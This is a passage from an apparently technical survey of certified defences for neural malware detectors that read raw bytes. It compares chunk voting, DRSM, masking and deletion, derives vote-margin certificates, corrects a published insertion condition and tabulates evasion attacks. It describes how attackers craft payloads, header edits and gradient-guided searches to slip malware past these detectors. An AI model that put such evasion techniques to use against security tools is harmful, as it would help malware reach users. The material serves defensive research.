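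Only Ponte and colleagues compared all four placements on the same training files. They used fixed chunks of 32,768 bytes, 12 equal parts, random chunks of 10% and ordered chunks of 10%. With MalConv as the base classifier, every version had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the plain network. The comparison with the plain network isn't quite fair, because they set its threshold to give 1% false alarms but left the chunk detectors at a simple majority.

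On files from 2019 to 2022, plain MalConv scored 0.52, fixed chunks scored 0.45, and the other three scored 0.55 or 0.56. Chunk voting therefore does little about the decline on newer malware. Ponte and colleagues suggest that fixed-size chunks give more weight to the headers, which change less over time than code does. But equal votes should give the headers less weight, because a million-byte file has 31 chunks of 32,768 bytes and the headers usually affect only one of them. Fixed chunks did not help BBDNN either, which scored 0.66 with them and 0.67 without.

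### Training time and speed

Gibert and colleagues timed their detectors in both studies. They used different computers, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Study | Detector | Training (minutes per pass) | CPU (seconds per file) | GPU (seconds per file) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA and SCA | plain MalConv | 22.06 | 0.097 | 0.006 |
| RCA and SCA | masking | 44.95 | 1.653 | 0.259 |
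| RCA and SCA | RCA | 4.10 | 0.230 | 0.026 |
| RCA and SCA | SCA | 4.10 | 0.287 | 0.023 |
| Fixed-size chunks | plain MalConv | – | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Fixed-size chunks | masking, 20 copies | – | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| Fixed-size chunks | deletion, 20 copies | – | 0.274 | 0.028 |
| Fixed-size chunks | 512-byte chunks | – | 0.054 | 0.024 |

A training pass over chunks takes less than a fifth as long as a pass over whole files. Chunk detectors may need more passes, though, which would reduce the time saved over a complete training run. On a CPU, chunk voting takes two to four times as long per file as plain MalConv, but masking takes at least five times as long as chunk voting. The slowdown depends on the network. With AvastConv, voting over 1,024-byte chunks took 0.67 seconds on a CPU, 12 times as long as the plain network.

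Ponte and colleagues found fixed-size chunks slightly faster than the plain network. Their speed score is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the average time per file in seconds on a CPU. For MalConv, the scores correspond to about 0.02 seconds for the plain network, 0.01 for fixed-size chunks or 12 equal parts, and 0.17 for random or ordered 10% chunks. Deletion took about 1.7 seconds and masking about 2.4.

The two results are compatible. A million-byte file splits into 31 chunks of the size that Ponte and colleagues used but 1,954 chunks of 512 bytes, and each chunk adds some overhead. Plain MalConv also pads shorter files to 2 MB and processes the padding, which a chunk detector can skip. Random and ordered chunks take longer to process when they overlap, because the detector reads the same bytes several times. For example, a hundred chunks that each cover 5% of a file add up to five times its length.

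### What a chunk cannot show

A network that reads the whole file can use relationships between parts of the file. For example, it can detect a mismatch between the section table and the sections themselves, or the combination of few imported functions and a large block of random-looking data. A chunk detector can do this only if both pieces of evidence fall in the same chunk. Voting doesn't restore this ability, because it counts the classifications of the chunks without comparing their contents.

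Splitting a file into 2,048-byte chunks undermines the main reason for using MalConvGCT, its ability to relate distant parts of a file, because its context vector then covers only one chunk. MalConvGCT and MalConv had similar accuracy on chunks, although in Gibert's tests they were also close on whole files.

The smallest chunks, at 512 bytes, make MalConv's global max pooling redundant, because each holds only one complete 500-byte window and 12 spare bytes. MalConv in effect classifies each window separately, and the majority vote combines the results. A 4,096-byte chunk holds eight windows, so pooling still takes the maximum across several of them.

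Gibert and colleagues see this restriction as an advantage because a chunk detector cannot rely on header quirks the way undefended MalConv does. In a large file, only about one in 100 of SCA's chunks and hardly any of RCA's contain header bytes, yet both were about 97% accurate. Code, data and resources evidently contain enough information to classify most of these programs. Some of that information may still be incidental, such as traces of a particular compiler or packer.

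### Score maps for analysts

Because the detector scores each chunk separately, the scores can also show which parts of a file look malicious. Gibert and colleagues plot the scores along the file and propose the plot as a guide for analysts, who could start with the highest-scoring chunks. Integrated gradients also locate the bytes that contributed to a classification, but they require many extra gradient computations, whereas the chunk scores are already computed for the vote.

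Gibert and colleagues show maps for files from two malware families, AutoInject and GandCrab. The maps look similar within each family and different between the two. An analyst might use such maps to recognise a new file as a variant of a known family. But with only a few examples and no measure of similarity, the maps don't show how often such a match would be right.

Gibert and colleagues did not compare the maps with code that analysts had identified as malicious, so it is unclear whether a high score marks malicious code. The network learned to recognise chunks that come from malicious files, including icons, common libraries and padding. A high score could therefore point to a packer that criminals often use as easily as to the routine that encrypts a victim's documents. Even a low error rate would produce many false leads. If the network wrongly flagged 5% of the 512-byte chunks in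 a harmless million-byte program, its map would mark about 98 chunks as suspicious.

Chunk size limits how precisely a map of the scores can locate anything. A 512-byte chunk may hold little more than one function, while a 50,000-byte chunk, 5% of a large program, can hold hundreds. Overlapping chunks allow a finer estimate because an analyst can see where the scores rise and fall, but each score still describes a whole chunk.

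A map might also reveal an attack, because a long benign payload inside malware should appear as an unbroken run of low scores. Gibert and colleagues suggest finding and removing such content as future work. Ordinary library code could produce a similar run, so deleting everything with a low score would also remove genuine parts of the program.

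## What chunk voting can prove

A payload written in one piece touches few chunks, so a defender can calculate the most it could shift the vote margin. If the original verdict leads by more than that, no such payload of the same size can overturn it, whatever bytes the attacker writes. Levine and Feizi proved this for bands of an image, and Saha et al. and Gibert et al. applied the argument to files.

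### The certificate for overwritten bytes

Suppose a detector cuts a file into consecutive chunks of z bytes and an attacker overwrites p consecutive bytes. A patch that starts at a chunk boundary reaches ⌈p/z⌉ chunks, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A patch that starts partway through a chunk can reach one more. It therefore touches at most

Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1

chunks. With 512-byte chunks, a 10-byte patch can touch two if it straddles a boundary, and a 1,024-byte patch can touch three.

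The base classifier receives one chunk at a time, so its votes on untouched chunks cannot change. For the touched chunks, the proof assumes the worst case, in which all of them voted "malware" before the attack and all vote "benign" after it. As with image bands, each flip reduces the lead by two. If n_m chunks vote malware and n_b vote benign, the malware verdict holds whenever

n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ

A tie counts as malware, so a lead of 2Δ votes is enough to certify a malware verdict. A benign verdict needs a lead of at least 2Δ + 1, since an attacker could otherwise change it by forcing a tie.

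The argument does not depend on how the network works or what the attacker knows, so it holds even if the attacker has all the weights and unlimited computing time.

The certificate is exact because the detector can count every vote. A file of about a million bytes has only some 2,000 chunks of 512 bytes, and the detector already classifies all of them to reach its verdict, so certifying the result takes one subtraction. Random deletion has to estimate the vote from samples, and so would a scheme that draws chunks at random, such as RCA.

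The formula for Δ is slightly conservative when the patch size p is one more than a multiple of z, because it includes one chunk too many. For example, a single byte lies in one chunk, but the formula gives two.

### A worked example

A file of 1,048,576 bytes has 2,048 chunks of 512 bytes. If 1,500 chunks vote malware and 548 vote benign, the lead is 952 and the certificate holds for Δ up to 476. A patch of 475 × 512 = 243,200 bytes, or 23% of the file, stays within that limit because it overlaps at most 476 chunks, even if it starts partway through one. At worst, the patch would leave the vote tied at 1,024 to 1,024, and the detector would still label the file malware.

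If the attacker writes several patches, Gibert and colleagues add up the chunks that each one could touch:

Δ = Σ ( ⌈pᵢ/z⌉ + 1 )

Each 10-byte patch counts as two chunks because it could lie across a chunk boundary, so 238 patches use up the whole allowance of 476. Those patches contain only 2,380 bytes in total, about a hundredth of the size of the single patch that the same lead can withstand. Attackers may not be able to write across all those boundaries, but the proof has to hold even if they can.

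The same lead protects the file against any 476 overwritten bytes, however scattered, because each byte lies in only one chunk. Random deletion at a 99.5% rate can certify only 138 bytes, but its certificate also covers inserted and removed bytes.

Larger chunks hardly affect the certificate for one long patch, but they weaken it for scattered patches. With 4,096-byte chunks, the file would have 256 votes. If they split in nearly the same proportion, 188 to 68, the certificate would cover one patch of 241,664 bytes but only 30 scattered patches of 10 bytes each.

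Both groups use only the vote totals, but a defender could often prove more by also using the positions of the votes. The condition assumes that every touched chunk had voted malware, but an attacker gains nothing by changing chunks that had already voted benign. If the 548 benign votes were spread evenly through the example file, an attacker would have to touch about 650 consecutive chunks to reach 476 that had voted malware, and the certified patch size would grow to about 330,000 bytes.

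The certificate can also help with files that a detector labels benign. If a benign verdict is certified against patches of p bytes, the file cannot be malware that the detector would have caught before someone disguised it with such a patch, because undoing the patch would not change the verdict. A vendor could therefore send files labelled benign by a narrow vote margin for dynamic analysis. A certified file might still be malware that the detector misses even without a patch.

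### Insertions and the padding step

Appending a payload leaves the original chunks in place and adds new ones. A new chunk can give a vote to the benign side but takes none from the malware side, so it reduces the lead by one instead of two. For insertions, Gibert and colleagues therefore require only

n_m ≥ n_b + Δ

with Δ calculated as before. Under this condition, the example file could withstand 486,912 added bytes, twice the size of the largest certified patch.

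An injection inside the file is harder to certify because it can shift the content of every later chunk and change any of their votes. To deal with this, Gibert and colleagues have the detector pad the headers and each section with zeros at the end until each fills a whole number of chunks. With 2,048-byte chunks, for example, a 5,120-byte section grows to 6,144 bytes and fills three chunks. If an attacker inserts data in front of the section, the detector still cuts the section into the same three chunks. The detector pads only its own copy of the file, so the program does not change.

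At z = 512 the step often changes little, because the sizes of Windows sections are usually already multiples of 512 bytes. It has more effect with larger chunks, where it also gives short sections more weight. With 4,096-byte chunks, eight new 512-byte sections get eight votes, while a single section containing the same 4,096 bytes gets one.

DRSM has no such padding step, so inserted bytes shift the content of all later windows. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this for the attack that extends the DOS header, and in the final version of their paper they changed that attack from "fully" to "partially" within their threat model. Their certificate still covers appended bytes, since appending requires a lead smaller than 2Δ. They say that using section information would require disassembling the file, but the padding step needs only the section boundaries, which the section table lists.

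### Testing the insertion condition

A 1,023-byte file split into 512-byte chunks shows a gap in the published condition. The second chunk is one byte short, and both chunks vote malware, so the lead is two. For an appended payload of 512 bytes, Δ is also two, and the condition certifies the file.

The first payload byte fills the gap in the second chunk, and the other 511 bytes form a third chunk. In the worst case, the second chunk flips to benign and the third also votes benign. The vote changes from 2–0 to 1–2, so the detector classifies the file as benign. The lead has fallen by three, one more than the condition allows for.

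If the file's end were aligned, the payload would start in a new chunk and the worst result would be 2–1. The padding step aligns the end when the file ends with a section, but not when the file already has an overlay of uneven length, because the section table does not mark where the old overlay ends and the payload begins.

Lengthening a section can also produce a chunk that mixes original and added bytes. With 2,048-byte chunks, the detector pads a 1,536-byte section with 512 zeros. An attacker who extends the section writes payload where the detector would have put those zeros.

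Gibert and colleagues recognise in their main text that appending bytes can affect the last original chunk. In the appendix proof, they count this mixed chunk once, although it can reduce the lead by two votes. They show that neither side's total can change by more than Δ, then conclude that a lead of Δ is enough. This does not follow, because if one total falls by Δ while the other rises by Δ, the lead shrinks by 2Δ.

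A correct proof must also use the fact that one insertion leaves all but one of the original chunks unchanged. The malware total can then fall by at most one. The table gives the lead that suffices in each case.

| Where the payload goes | Most malware votes lost | Most benign votes gained | Sufficient lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over existing bytes | Δ | Δ | 2Δ |
| In new chunks, starting at a boundary | 0 | Δ − 1 | Δ − 1 |
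| In a partly filled chunk and then new ones | 1 | Δ | Δ + 1 |

The published condition therefore requires one more vote than necessary for aligned insertions, but one too few for all others. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 would fix the condition for a single payload. If there are several, each one that shares a chunk with original content requires an extra vote.

### Header edits

An injection nearly always changes the headers too, for example to list a new section or correct pointers. These edits overwrite existing bytes, so the file contains a patch as well as an insertion. The theorem does not cover this case, because it applies only to files that differ from the original only in the payload.

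Each header chunk that an injection edits can flip from malware to benign and cost two votes. If the headers occupy 1,024 bytes, that is up to four votes with 512-byte chunks and two with larger ones. A safe condition for one injection is

n_m ≥ n_b + Δ + 1 + 2h

where h is the number of edited header chunks. This still assumes that the detector pads the original sections as before. The padding depends on the section table, which the attacker can edit, so a false section size that Windows tolerated might move the chunk boundaries. Nor does the condition cover an attack that inserts bytes in the middle of the headers or a section, because the proof allows insertions only between sections, at their ends, in new sections or in the overlay.

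The extra votes make little difference for a large file. In the worked example, they reduce the largest certified injection from 486,912 bytes to 484,352. For a 100,000-byte program, the reduction is about 2.6% of the file's length with 512-byte chunks but 12% with 4,096-byte chunks. The published certified accuracy for injections is therefore probably somewhat too high, mainly for large chunks and small files. Appending data to the overlay needs no header edits, so the only correction there is for the missing vote from a mixed chunk.

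### Certified accuracy with fixed-size chunks

Gibert and colleagues measured patches and payloads as a percentage of each file's original length. The table shows their results for MalConv. Each row pairs a patch with an insertion twice as long, because the two require almost the same lead.

| Patch | Certified, z = 512 (%) | Certified, z = 4,096 (%) | Insertion | Certified, z = 512 (%) | Certified, z = 4,096 (%) |
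|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.77 | 91.51 | 10% | 94.94 | 93.50 |
| 10% | 93.49 | 89.77 | 20% | 93.68 | 92.18 |
| 20% | 88.21 | 83.52 | 40% | 88.49 | 87.10 |
| 30% | 80.46 | 71.59 | 60% | 81.78 | 79.28 |
| 40% | 62.49 | 49.06 | 80% | 65.08 | 58.11 |
| 45% | 40.26 | 25.34 | 90% | 43.06 | 32.04 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With 512-byte chunks, the patch and insertion results are nearly identical. Both are calculated from the same vote counts, so the insertion results are not separate evidence that the defence works. The insertion results also depend on the published insertion condition.

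A file withstands a 10% patch if roughly 60% of its chunks vote for the correct label, and a 45% patch if about 95% do. The certified accuracy figures therefore imply that about 40% of the test files had almost unanimous votes with 512-byte chunks. Certified accuracy falls to zero at 50% for any network, because changing half the chunks plus one can overturn even a unanimous vote.

Larger chunks give lower certified accuracy because certifying a file against any patch longer than one byte requires a lead of at least four votes, and a small file split into large chunks may not have four votes. This probably explains why MalConv's certified accuracy for 1% patches was 91.96% with 4,096-byte chunks, 4.3 percentage points below its clean accuracy. With 512-byte chunks it was 95.36%, 0.7 points below clean accuracy.

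The other two networks gave similar results at z = 512. For 10% patches, MalConvGCT reached 92.86% and AvastConv 94.06%. For MalConvGCT with 4,096-byte chunks, the published certified accuracy for 1% insertions (95.10%) is higher than the clean accuracy (93.26%). This is impossible on the same files, because a file must be classified correctly to count as certified, so one of the figures must be wrong or come from different files.

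Gibert and colleagues also report certified accuracy for specific attacks on their sample of 500 malicious files. For MalConv with 512-byte chunks, it was 96.6% for 4,096 bytes injected behind the headers, 95.4% for 10,000 bytes of padding and slack, 93.4% for ten benign sections added by GAMMA, and 81.6% for all the attacks combined. It was 96.8% both with no attack and with 1,024 bytes injected, but the insertion condition does not account for the header edits that such an injection needs.

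### Certified accuracy of DRSM

Saha and colleagues report certified accuracy of 12.2% to 53.97% at Δ = 2, where the attacker can change two windows. Window size differs between versions, so Δ = 2 allows a much longer patch in some than in others. The last column uses their detailed results to compare all versions at the same patch size.

| Version | Longest patch at Δ = 2 (KB) | Certified accuracy at Δ = 2 (%) | Certified accuracy for 240 KB (%) |
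|---|---|---|---|
| 4 windows | 500 | 12.20 | 12.20 |
| 8 windows | 250 | 40.85 | 40.85 |
| 12 windows | 170 | 46.21 | 32.90 |
| 16 windows | 120 | 49.17 | 31.79 |
| 20 windows | 100 | 52.68 | 38.82 |
| 24 windows | 80 | 53.97 | 45.10 |

The paper lists 200 KB for the four-window version, but its formula allows 500 KB. Saha and colleagues conclude that more windows improve certified accuracy. That holds at Δ = 2, but partly because the attacker gets fewer bytes. At 240 KB the pattern is irregular, and eight windows give higher certified accuracy than 12, 16 or 20. The text also reports certified accuracy of 37 to 64% for 200 KB patches, whereas the detailed results imply about 12 to 47%.

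With four windows, no benign file can be certified, because a benign verdict needs a lead of more than four votes and there are only four. The 12.2% must therefore all be malware. If the test set is half malware, as the full PACE dataset is, this is about a quarter of the malicious files.

File length probably also explains much of the low certified accuracy in the other versions. Saha and colleagues say that DRSM ignores the padding after a short file, so windows containing only padding presumably do not vote. If so, a malicious file would have to extend into at least four windows to be certified at Δ = 2, which requires more than 1.5 MB in the four-window version and roughly 250 KB in the 24-window version.

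### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

The certified accuracies of 93.49% for fixed-size chunks and 53.97% for DRSM can't be compared directly because they cover different patch sizes. The fixed-size chunk figure is for patches of 10% of each file, which is 1,000 bytes in a 10,000-byte program. DRSM's is for patches of up to 80 KB, whatever the file's length. An 80 KB patch covers at least half of any file shorter than 160 KB, so no majority vote over separate chunks could certify such a file against it.

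The test files also differ, since one group used BODMAS and the other PACE. A fair comparison would test both detectors on the same files, against payloads of the same number of bytes. Bytes also describe real attacks better than percentages do, because a payload that needs a few thousand bytes to work needs them even in a small program. Percentages therefore make small files look easier to protect than they are.

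### Competing claims to be first

Several of these papers claim to present the first certified defence of their kind. Huang and colleagues posted the first version of their deletion method in February 2023. *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the DRSM paper dated 20 March, claimed the first use of an ablation-based certified defence for raw malware bytes. In the final version, published in 2024, Saha and colleagues made the broader claim that DRSM was the first defence with certified robustness for static detection of malware executables, and described the deletion method as concurrent work.

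The abstract of Gibert and colleagues' 2023 workshop paper presents certificates for patch and append attacks without claiming to be first. In their 2024 extension, they say they know of no other deterministic certified defence for neural malware detectors that read raw bytes. They also call theirs the first model-agnostic one, meaning it works with any base classifier. They do not cite DRSM, which had used the same deterministic argument in March 2023. The deletion method, which they discuss in the same paper, also works with any base classifier.

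Going by these dates, Huang and colleagues produced the first certificate for raw-byte malware detectors, and Saha and colleagues produced the first deterministic one based on chunks. Gibert and colleagues' clearest addition is the padding step, which extends the chunk certificate to injections once the condition includes the missing votes.

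## Results of the attacks on each defence

Attack tests cover only the edits that someone tried, whereas a certificate covers every possible edit up to a stated size. However, attack tests can include defences that have no certificate and payloads too large to certify. A failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker searched badly, so the strength of the search matters as much as the results.

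### Non-negative weights

Fleshman and colleagues proposed non-negative weights for MalConv in 2018. These weights remove the filters that count towards "benign", which appended bytes have to activate to mislead MalConv. In a simplified version with one layer after the pooling step, which gives the maximum response hᵢ of each filter i, the score is

f(x) = σ( b + w₁h₁ + … + w₁₂₈h₁₂₈ ), with every wᵢ ≥ 0

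Raising any hᵢ can then only raise the malware score, so appending benign content should never help an attacker. The network also can no longer recognise signs of benign software. In tests by Saha and colleagues, its clean accuracy was 88.36%, compared with 98.61% for ordinary MalConv.

The protection from non-negative weights depends on how the network computes its final probability. Some versions have separate benign and malware outputs and compare them using the softmax function. If a filter has a weight of 1 for malware and 3 for benign, a stronger response favours "benign" even though both weights are non-negative, because only the difference between the two outputs matters. Gibert and colleagues point out that a non-negative model released for a public evasion competition had this flaw. They left the defence out of their tests because they could not reproduce the original results.

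The non-negative network that Saha and colleagues tested may have had a similar flaw. Appending bytes let 23.5% of files evade it, which should be nearly impossible if the constraint works as intended. They describe constraining only the last layer, and they describe MalConv as ending with a softmax, either of which could explain the result.

Header edits evaded MalConv with non-negative weights more often than ordinary MalConv, at 58 to 58.5% compared with 16.5 to 49.5%. Non-negative weights do not prevent an attacker from overwriting bytes that raise the malware score. The evasion rate for the non-negative model was nearly the same for all three kinds of header edit, so the same files may have been close to the threshold each time.

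### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network with edited malware during training and teaches it to label those files as malware. Lucas and colleagues (2023) trained a raw-byte detector on weaker versions of the in-place replacement, displacement and padding attacks. They then combined replacement and displacement in a stronger attack. According to Gibert and colleagues, the trained detector's accuracy under this attack was 49%, compared with 25% for the original detector.

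The detector therefore missed about half of the files, even though it had been trained on weaker forms of both techniques. An attack unlike those used in training could evade it more often. Adversarial training can also reduce detection of unmodified malware. Saha and colleagues report that training on one version of Kreuk's append attack lowered the detection rate to between 84.4% and 90.1%.

Adversarial training requires a lot of computation because the defender has to generate new adversarial files throughout training. Ponte and colleagues left it out of their benchmark for this reason. The fastest published method needed 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest took months. Smoothing avoids this extra computation because it trains on partial copies of ordinary files and does not need to know which attack to expect.

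### Smoothed detectors on BODMAS

Gibert and colleagues attacked smoothed detectors in two studies, the first on RCA and SCA and the second on fixed-size chunks. Both used BODMAS files of up to 1 MB and a sample of 500 malicious files. A genetic algorithm chose the payloads used against the smoothed detectors. In the second study, the algorithm kept ten candidate payloads and ran for at most 50 rounds, and the detectors that used random copies classified each file by a vote over 20 copies.

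The table gives the percentage of the 500 files that each detector still caught. The padding and slack attack used 10,000 bytes, Shift injected 4,096 bytes behind the headers, and GAMMA added ten benign sections. The combined attack injected 4,096 bytes behind the headers, enlarged the code caves, added five benign sections and appended 10,000 bytes. The last three rows come from the study of RCA and SCA.

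| Network | Detector | No attack | Padding and slack | Shift | GAMMA | Code caves | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | undefended | 94.2 | 85.0 | 35.6 | 26.2 | 22.2 | 33.0 |
| MalConv | masking | 97.6 | 90.0 | 49.2 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| MalConv | deletion | 97.8 | 73.8 | 77.2 | 91.8 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| MalConv | 512-byte chunks | 96.8 | 95.8 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 85.2 |
| MalConvGCT | undefended | 95.0 | 70.2 | 76.8 | 93.8 | 62.6 | 81.0 |
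| MalConvGCT | masking | 99.0 | 96.0 | 81.6 | 97.0 | 82.4 | 75.2 |
| MalConvGCT | deletion | 98.8 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 96.8 | 58.0 | 66.8 |
| MalConvGCT | 2,048-byte chunks | 97.0 | 96.2 | 96.6 | 93.0 | 95.4 | 83.0 |
| AvastConv | undefended | 97.8 | 93.6 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| AvastConv | masking | 98.4 | 85.6 | 52.4 | 74.2 | 40.0 | 33.4 |
| AvastConv | deletion | 97.4 | 89.2 | 52.4 | 74.6 | 36.8 | 29.2 |
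| AvastConv | 1,024-byte chunks | 94.2 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 79.2 |
| MalConv | undefended | 97.0 | – | 40.8 | 42.2 | – | – |
| MalConv | RCA | 97.8 | – | 97.0 | 95.2 | – | – |
| MalConv | SCA | 98.0 | – | 96.8 | 94.8 | – | – |

Chunk voting kept at least 93% accuracy against each individual attack in the table, on all three networks. With MalConv, it caught 85.2% of files under the combined attack, compared with 66.0% for deletion, 33.0% for the undefended network and 25.0% for masking. RCA and SCA were about as accurate as fixed-size chunks against Shift and GAMMA.

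Masking gave some protection against short payloads but less against longer ones. With MalConv, it caught 75.0% of files when Shift injected 1,024 bytes and 49.2% at 4,096 bytes. Most of the payload stays visible in every masked copy, so a longer payload gives the attacker more bytes to work with. Chunk voting with the same network caught at least 96.6% of files under Shift at every payload size. A 4,096-byte payload adds only about eight chunks of 512 bytes, which can change the verdict only if the vote is already close.

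### Where smoothing did not help

Masking and deletion sometimes made a detector less accurate than it was with no defence. Across three networks and five attacks, masking lowered accuracy in four of the 15 cases and deletion in six. Deletion lowered accuracy under the padding and slack attack on all three networks, most clearly on MalConv, where the share of files detected fell from 85.0% to 73.8%. But deletion raised MalConv's accuracy under GAMMA from 26.2% to 91.8%, and it is unclear why its effects differed so much.

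Chunk voting did slightly worse than the undefended network in two cases. With AvastConv, it was 0.6 percentage points worse under padding and slack, mainly because the chunk version was less accurate to begin with. With MalConvGCT, it was 0.8 points worse under GAMMA, a difference of four files out of 500.

The GAMMA result for MalConvGCT depends partly on chunk size. With 512-byte chunks, the detector caught 94.6% of the files, slightly more than the undefended network's 93.8%. Gibert and colleagues explain that smaller chunks force the attacker to change more of them. Padding probably contributes too, since it gives short sections more weight when chunks are large. For example, adding ten 600-byte sections to a 100,000-byte program adds about 20 chunks to the original 196 when chunks are 512 bytes long. With 2,048-byte chunks, it adds ten to the original 49, which doubles the new sections'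 weight relative to the original file.

The choice of network can matter as much as smoothing. Undefended MalConvGCT detected 81.0% of files under the combined attack, far more than its masking and deletion versions and only two percentage points less than its chunk version. Its context vector, which uses evidence from the whole file, may reduce the influence of local benign content. The code-cave attack still cut its accuracy by about a third, so the network is not a defence by itself.

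### DRSM against nine attacks

Saha and colleagues tested DRSM on 200 malicious files that each detector had classified correctly before the attack. The attacker had the network's weights for eight of the attacks in the table, while an attacker using GAMMA saw only the final label. The figures are the percentages of files that evaded detection.

| Attack | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv | 4 windows | 8 windows | 12 windows | 16 windows | 24 windows |
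|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appending | 82.5 | 23.5 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slack | 79.5 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Extending the DOS header | 98.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| PE header fields | 26.5 | 58.5 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Part of the DOS header | 16.5 | 58.5 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full DOS header | 49.5 | 58.0 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
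| Displacement | 89.5 | 67.5 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| In-place replacement | 18.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GAMMA | 24.0 | 45.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

DRSM with four windows reduced the success rate of the appending attack from 82.5% to 10%. Extending the DOS header, which shifts the content of every window, still worked on 72% of files with four windows and 78% with eight.

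Saha and colleagues say that the least robust DRSM version improved robustness by 26.5 to 87.9%, depending on the attack. These figures are relative reductions in the attacks' success rates. The lower figure is too high, because the success rate of the full DOS header attack fell from 49.5% to 41.5%, a relative reduction of 16%.

That attack also shows how close many votes were. It overwrites bytes at the start of the file, so it can flip only one window's vote. Because ties count as malware, that changes the verdict only if the original lead was one vote or less. At least 83 of the 200 files must therefore have had such a narrow lead in both the four-window and the eight-window version. Many were probably short programs that filled only one window, so a single vote decided the verdict.

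Saha and colleagues suggest that header edits worked better against eight windows than against four because the edited positions covered more windows. This cannot be right for edits that don't move any of the file's contents. The headers normally occupy the first thousand bytes or so, well inside the eight-window version's first window, which covers about 250,000 bytes. A likelier explanation is that the two versions' networks, which were trained separately, relied on the headers to different degrees.

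Most attacks almost stopped working with 12 or more windows. This drop in attack success is surprisingly sharp, since each window in the 12-window version is still two-thirds as long as in the eight-window version. Smaller windows give short files extra votes, which may explain some of the change. But clean accuracy also falls as the number of windows grows, to 90.24% with 24 windows. If most of the additional errors are false alarms, some of the robustness comes from labelling more files, including benign ones, as malware.

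The results for code rewriting are the most surprising, because these attacks change bytes throughout the code and DRSM's certificate does not cover them. Displacement evaded MalConv with 89.5% of files, four-window DRSM with 42% and 24-window DRSM with 1%. Saha and colleagues suggest that the altered bytes have less effect when they are divided among several windows. The attacker needs strongly benign responses in most of DRSM's windows, which may not be possible under the test's limit of changes to 1% of the file's size.

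A 1% success rate means the attack succeeded on two of the 200 files. If these files are a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%, so the larger versions may not be equally robust even though their figures are identical.

### Weak searches

A small change in a chunk's score usually changes no votes, so a majority vote has no useful gradient. Both studies by Gibert and colleagues therefore used genetic search against smoothed detectors. But an attacker who has the weights can ignore the vote and attack the base classifier. Because each chunk is a separate input, the attacker can use gradients to push every chunk that contains payload towards "benign", as Saha and colleagues did with DRSM. An attacker could also average gradients over many random copies to attack masking, and could try the same with deletion.

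Access to the detector's weights can make a large difference to how often an attack succeeds. Saha and colleagues ran three of their attacks both with and without this access, using a genetic algorithm when they didn't have it. The table shows the percentage of files that evaded detection.

| Attack | MalConv, with weights | MalConv, without | 4 windows, with weights | 4 windows, without | 8 windows, with weights | 8 windows, without |
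|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE header fields | 26.5 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 4.5 |
| Part of the DOS header | 16.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Full DOS header | 49.5 | 10.0 | 41.5 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 0.0 |

With four windows, the full DOS header attack evaded detection in 83 of 200 cases (41.5%) when the attacker used the model's weights, down from 49.5% without smoothing. The success of genetic search fell from 10% to zero. Testing with genetic search alone would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of smoothing and suggested that four windows stop the attack completely.

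The BODMAS results also suggest that the search was weak. Undefended MalConvGCT caught 81.0% of files under the combined attack but only 62.6% under the code-cave attack alone, even though the combined attack includes enlarged code caves. Undefended MalConv and AvastConv also caught more files under the combined attack. A good search would not usually do worse with more places to write. With ten candidates per round and 50 rounds, the algorithm tests about 500 versions of a file, which is very few for choosing the values of more than 10,000 bytes.

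Voting also gives the search algorithm less information. For fixed-size chunks, the detector's score is the share of chunks that vote for each class. In a million-byte file with 512-byte chunks, one changed vote moves the score by only 0.05 percentage points. If a payload lowers a chunk's malware score without taking it below the threshold, the detector's score stays the same, so the algorithm can't detect the progress. An attacker who knows the base classifier can.

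Using random copies can also produce wrong verdicts by chance. Suppose that 60% of a file's possible masked copies look malicious. With 20 copies, the detector will still label the file benign about 13% of the time. An attacker who can query it repeatedly may therefore get a benign verdict without improving the payload. In the study of RCA and SCA, some attacks stopped as soon as the verdict became benign, so a few successes may be due to chance, which would make the randomized detectors look weaker than they are.

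The tests on DRSM also had limits. The append attack ran for only ten iterations, and Saha and colleagues noticed that it failed on some files that the network scored as exactly 1.0. At that score, the gradient of the final probability is practically zero, so it gives almost no guidance on how to change the appended bytes. An attacker could avoid this by using the network's output before it is converted to a probability. The true success rates may therefore be higher for both MalConv and DRSM.

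For payloads of the sizes tested, a better search could not push the accuracy of chunk detectors below their certified accuracy, apart from small corrections for the insertion condition. Under the combined attack, accuracy could therefore fall from 85.2% to as low as 81.6% for the MalConv version, and from 83.0% to as low as 69.6% for the MalConvGCT version. Masking and deletion, at the rates tested, have no such lower limit against these payloads.

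### Differences in the test settings

Gibert and colleagues set the deletion rate to 3% and say that this follows the original paper. But Huang and colleagues reported rates from 90 to 99.9%, including 97%, so someone may have confused the share deleted with the share kept. At a deletion rate of 3%, each copy of a file keeps about 9,700 bytes of a 10,000-byte payload, compared with about 50 bytes at 99.5%. The deletion results on BODMAS are therefore for a much milder defence than the one Huang and colleagues certified, and deletion could do better or worse at their rates.

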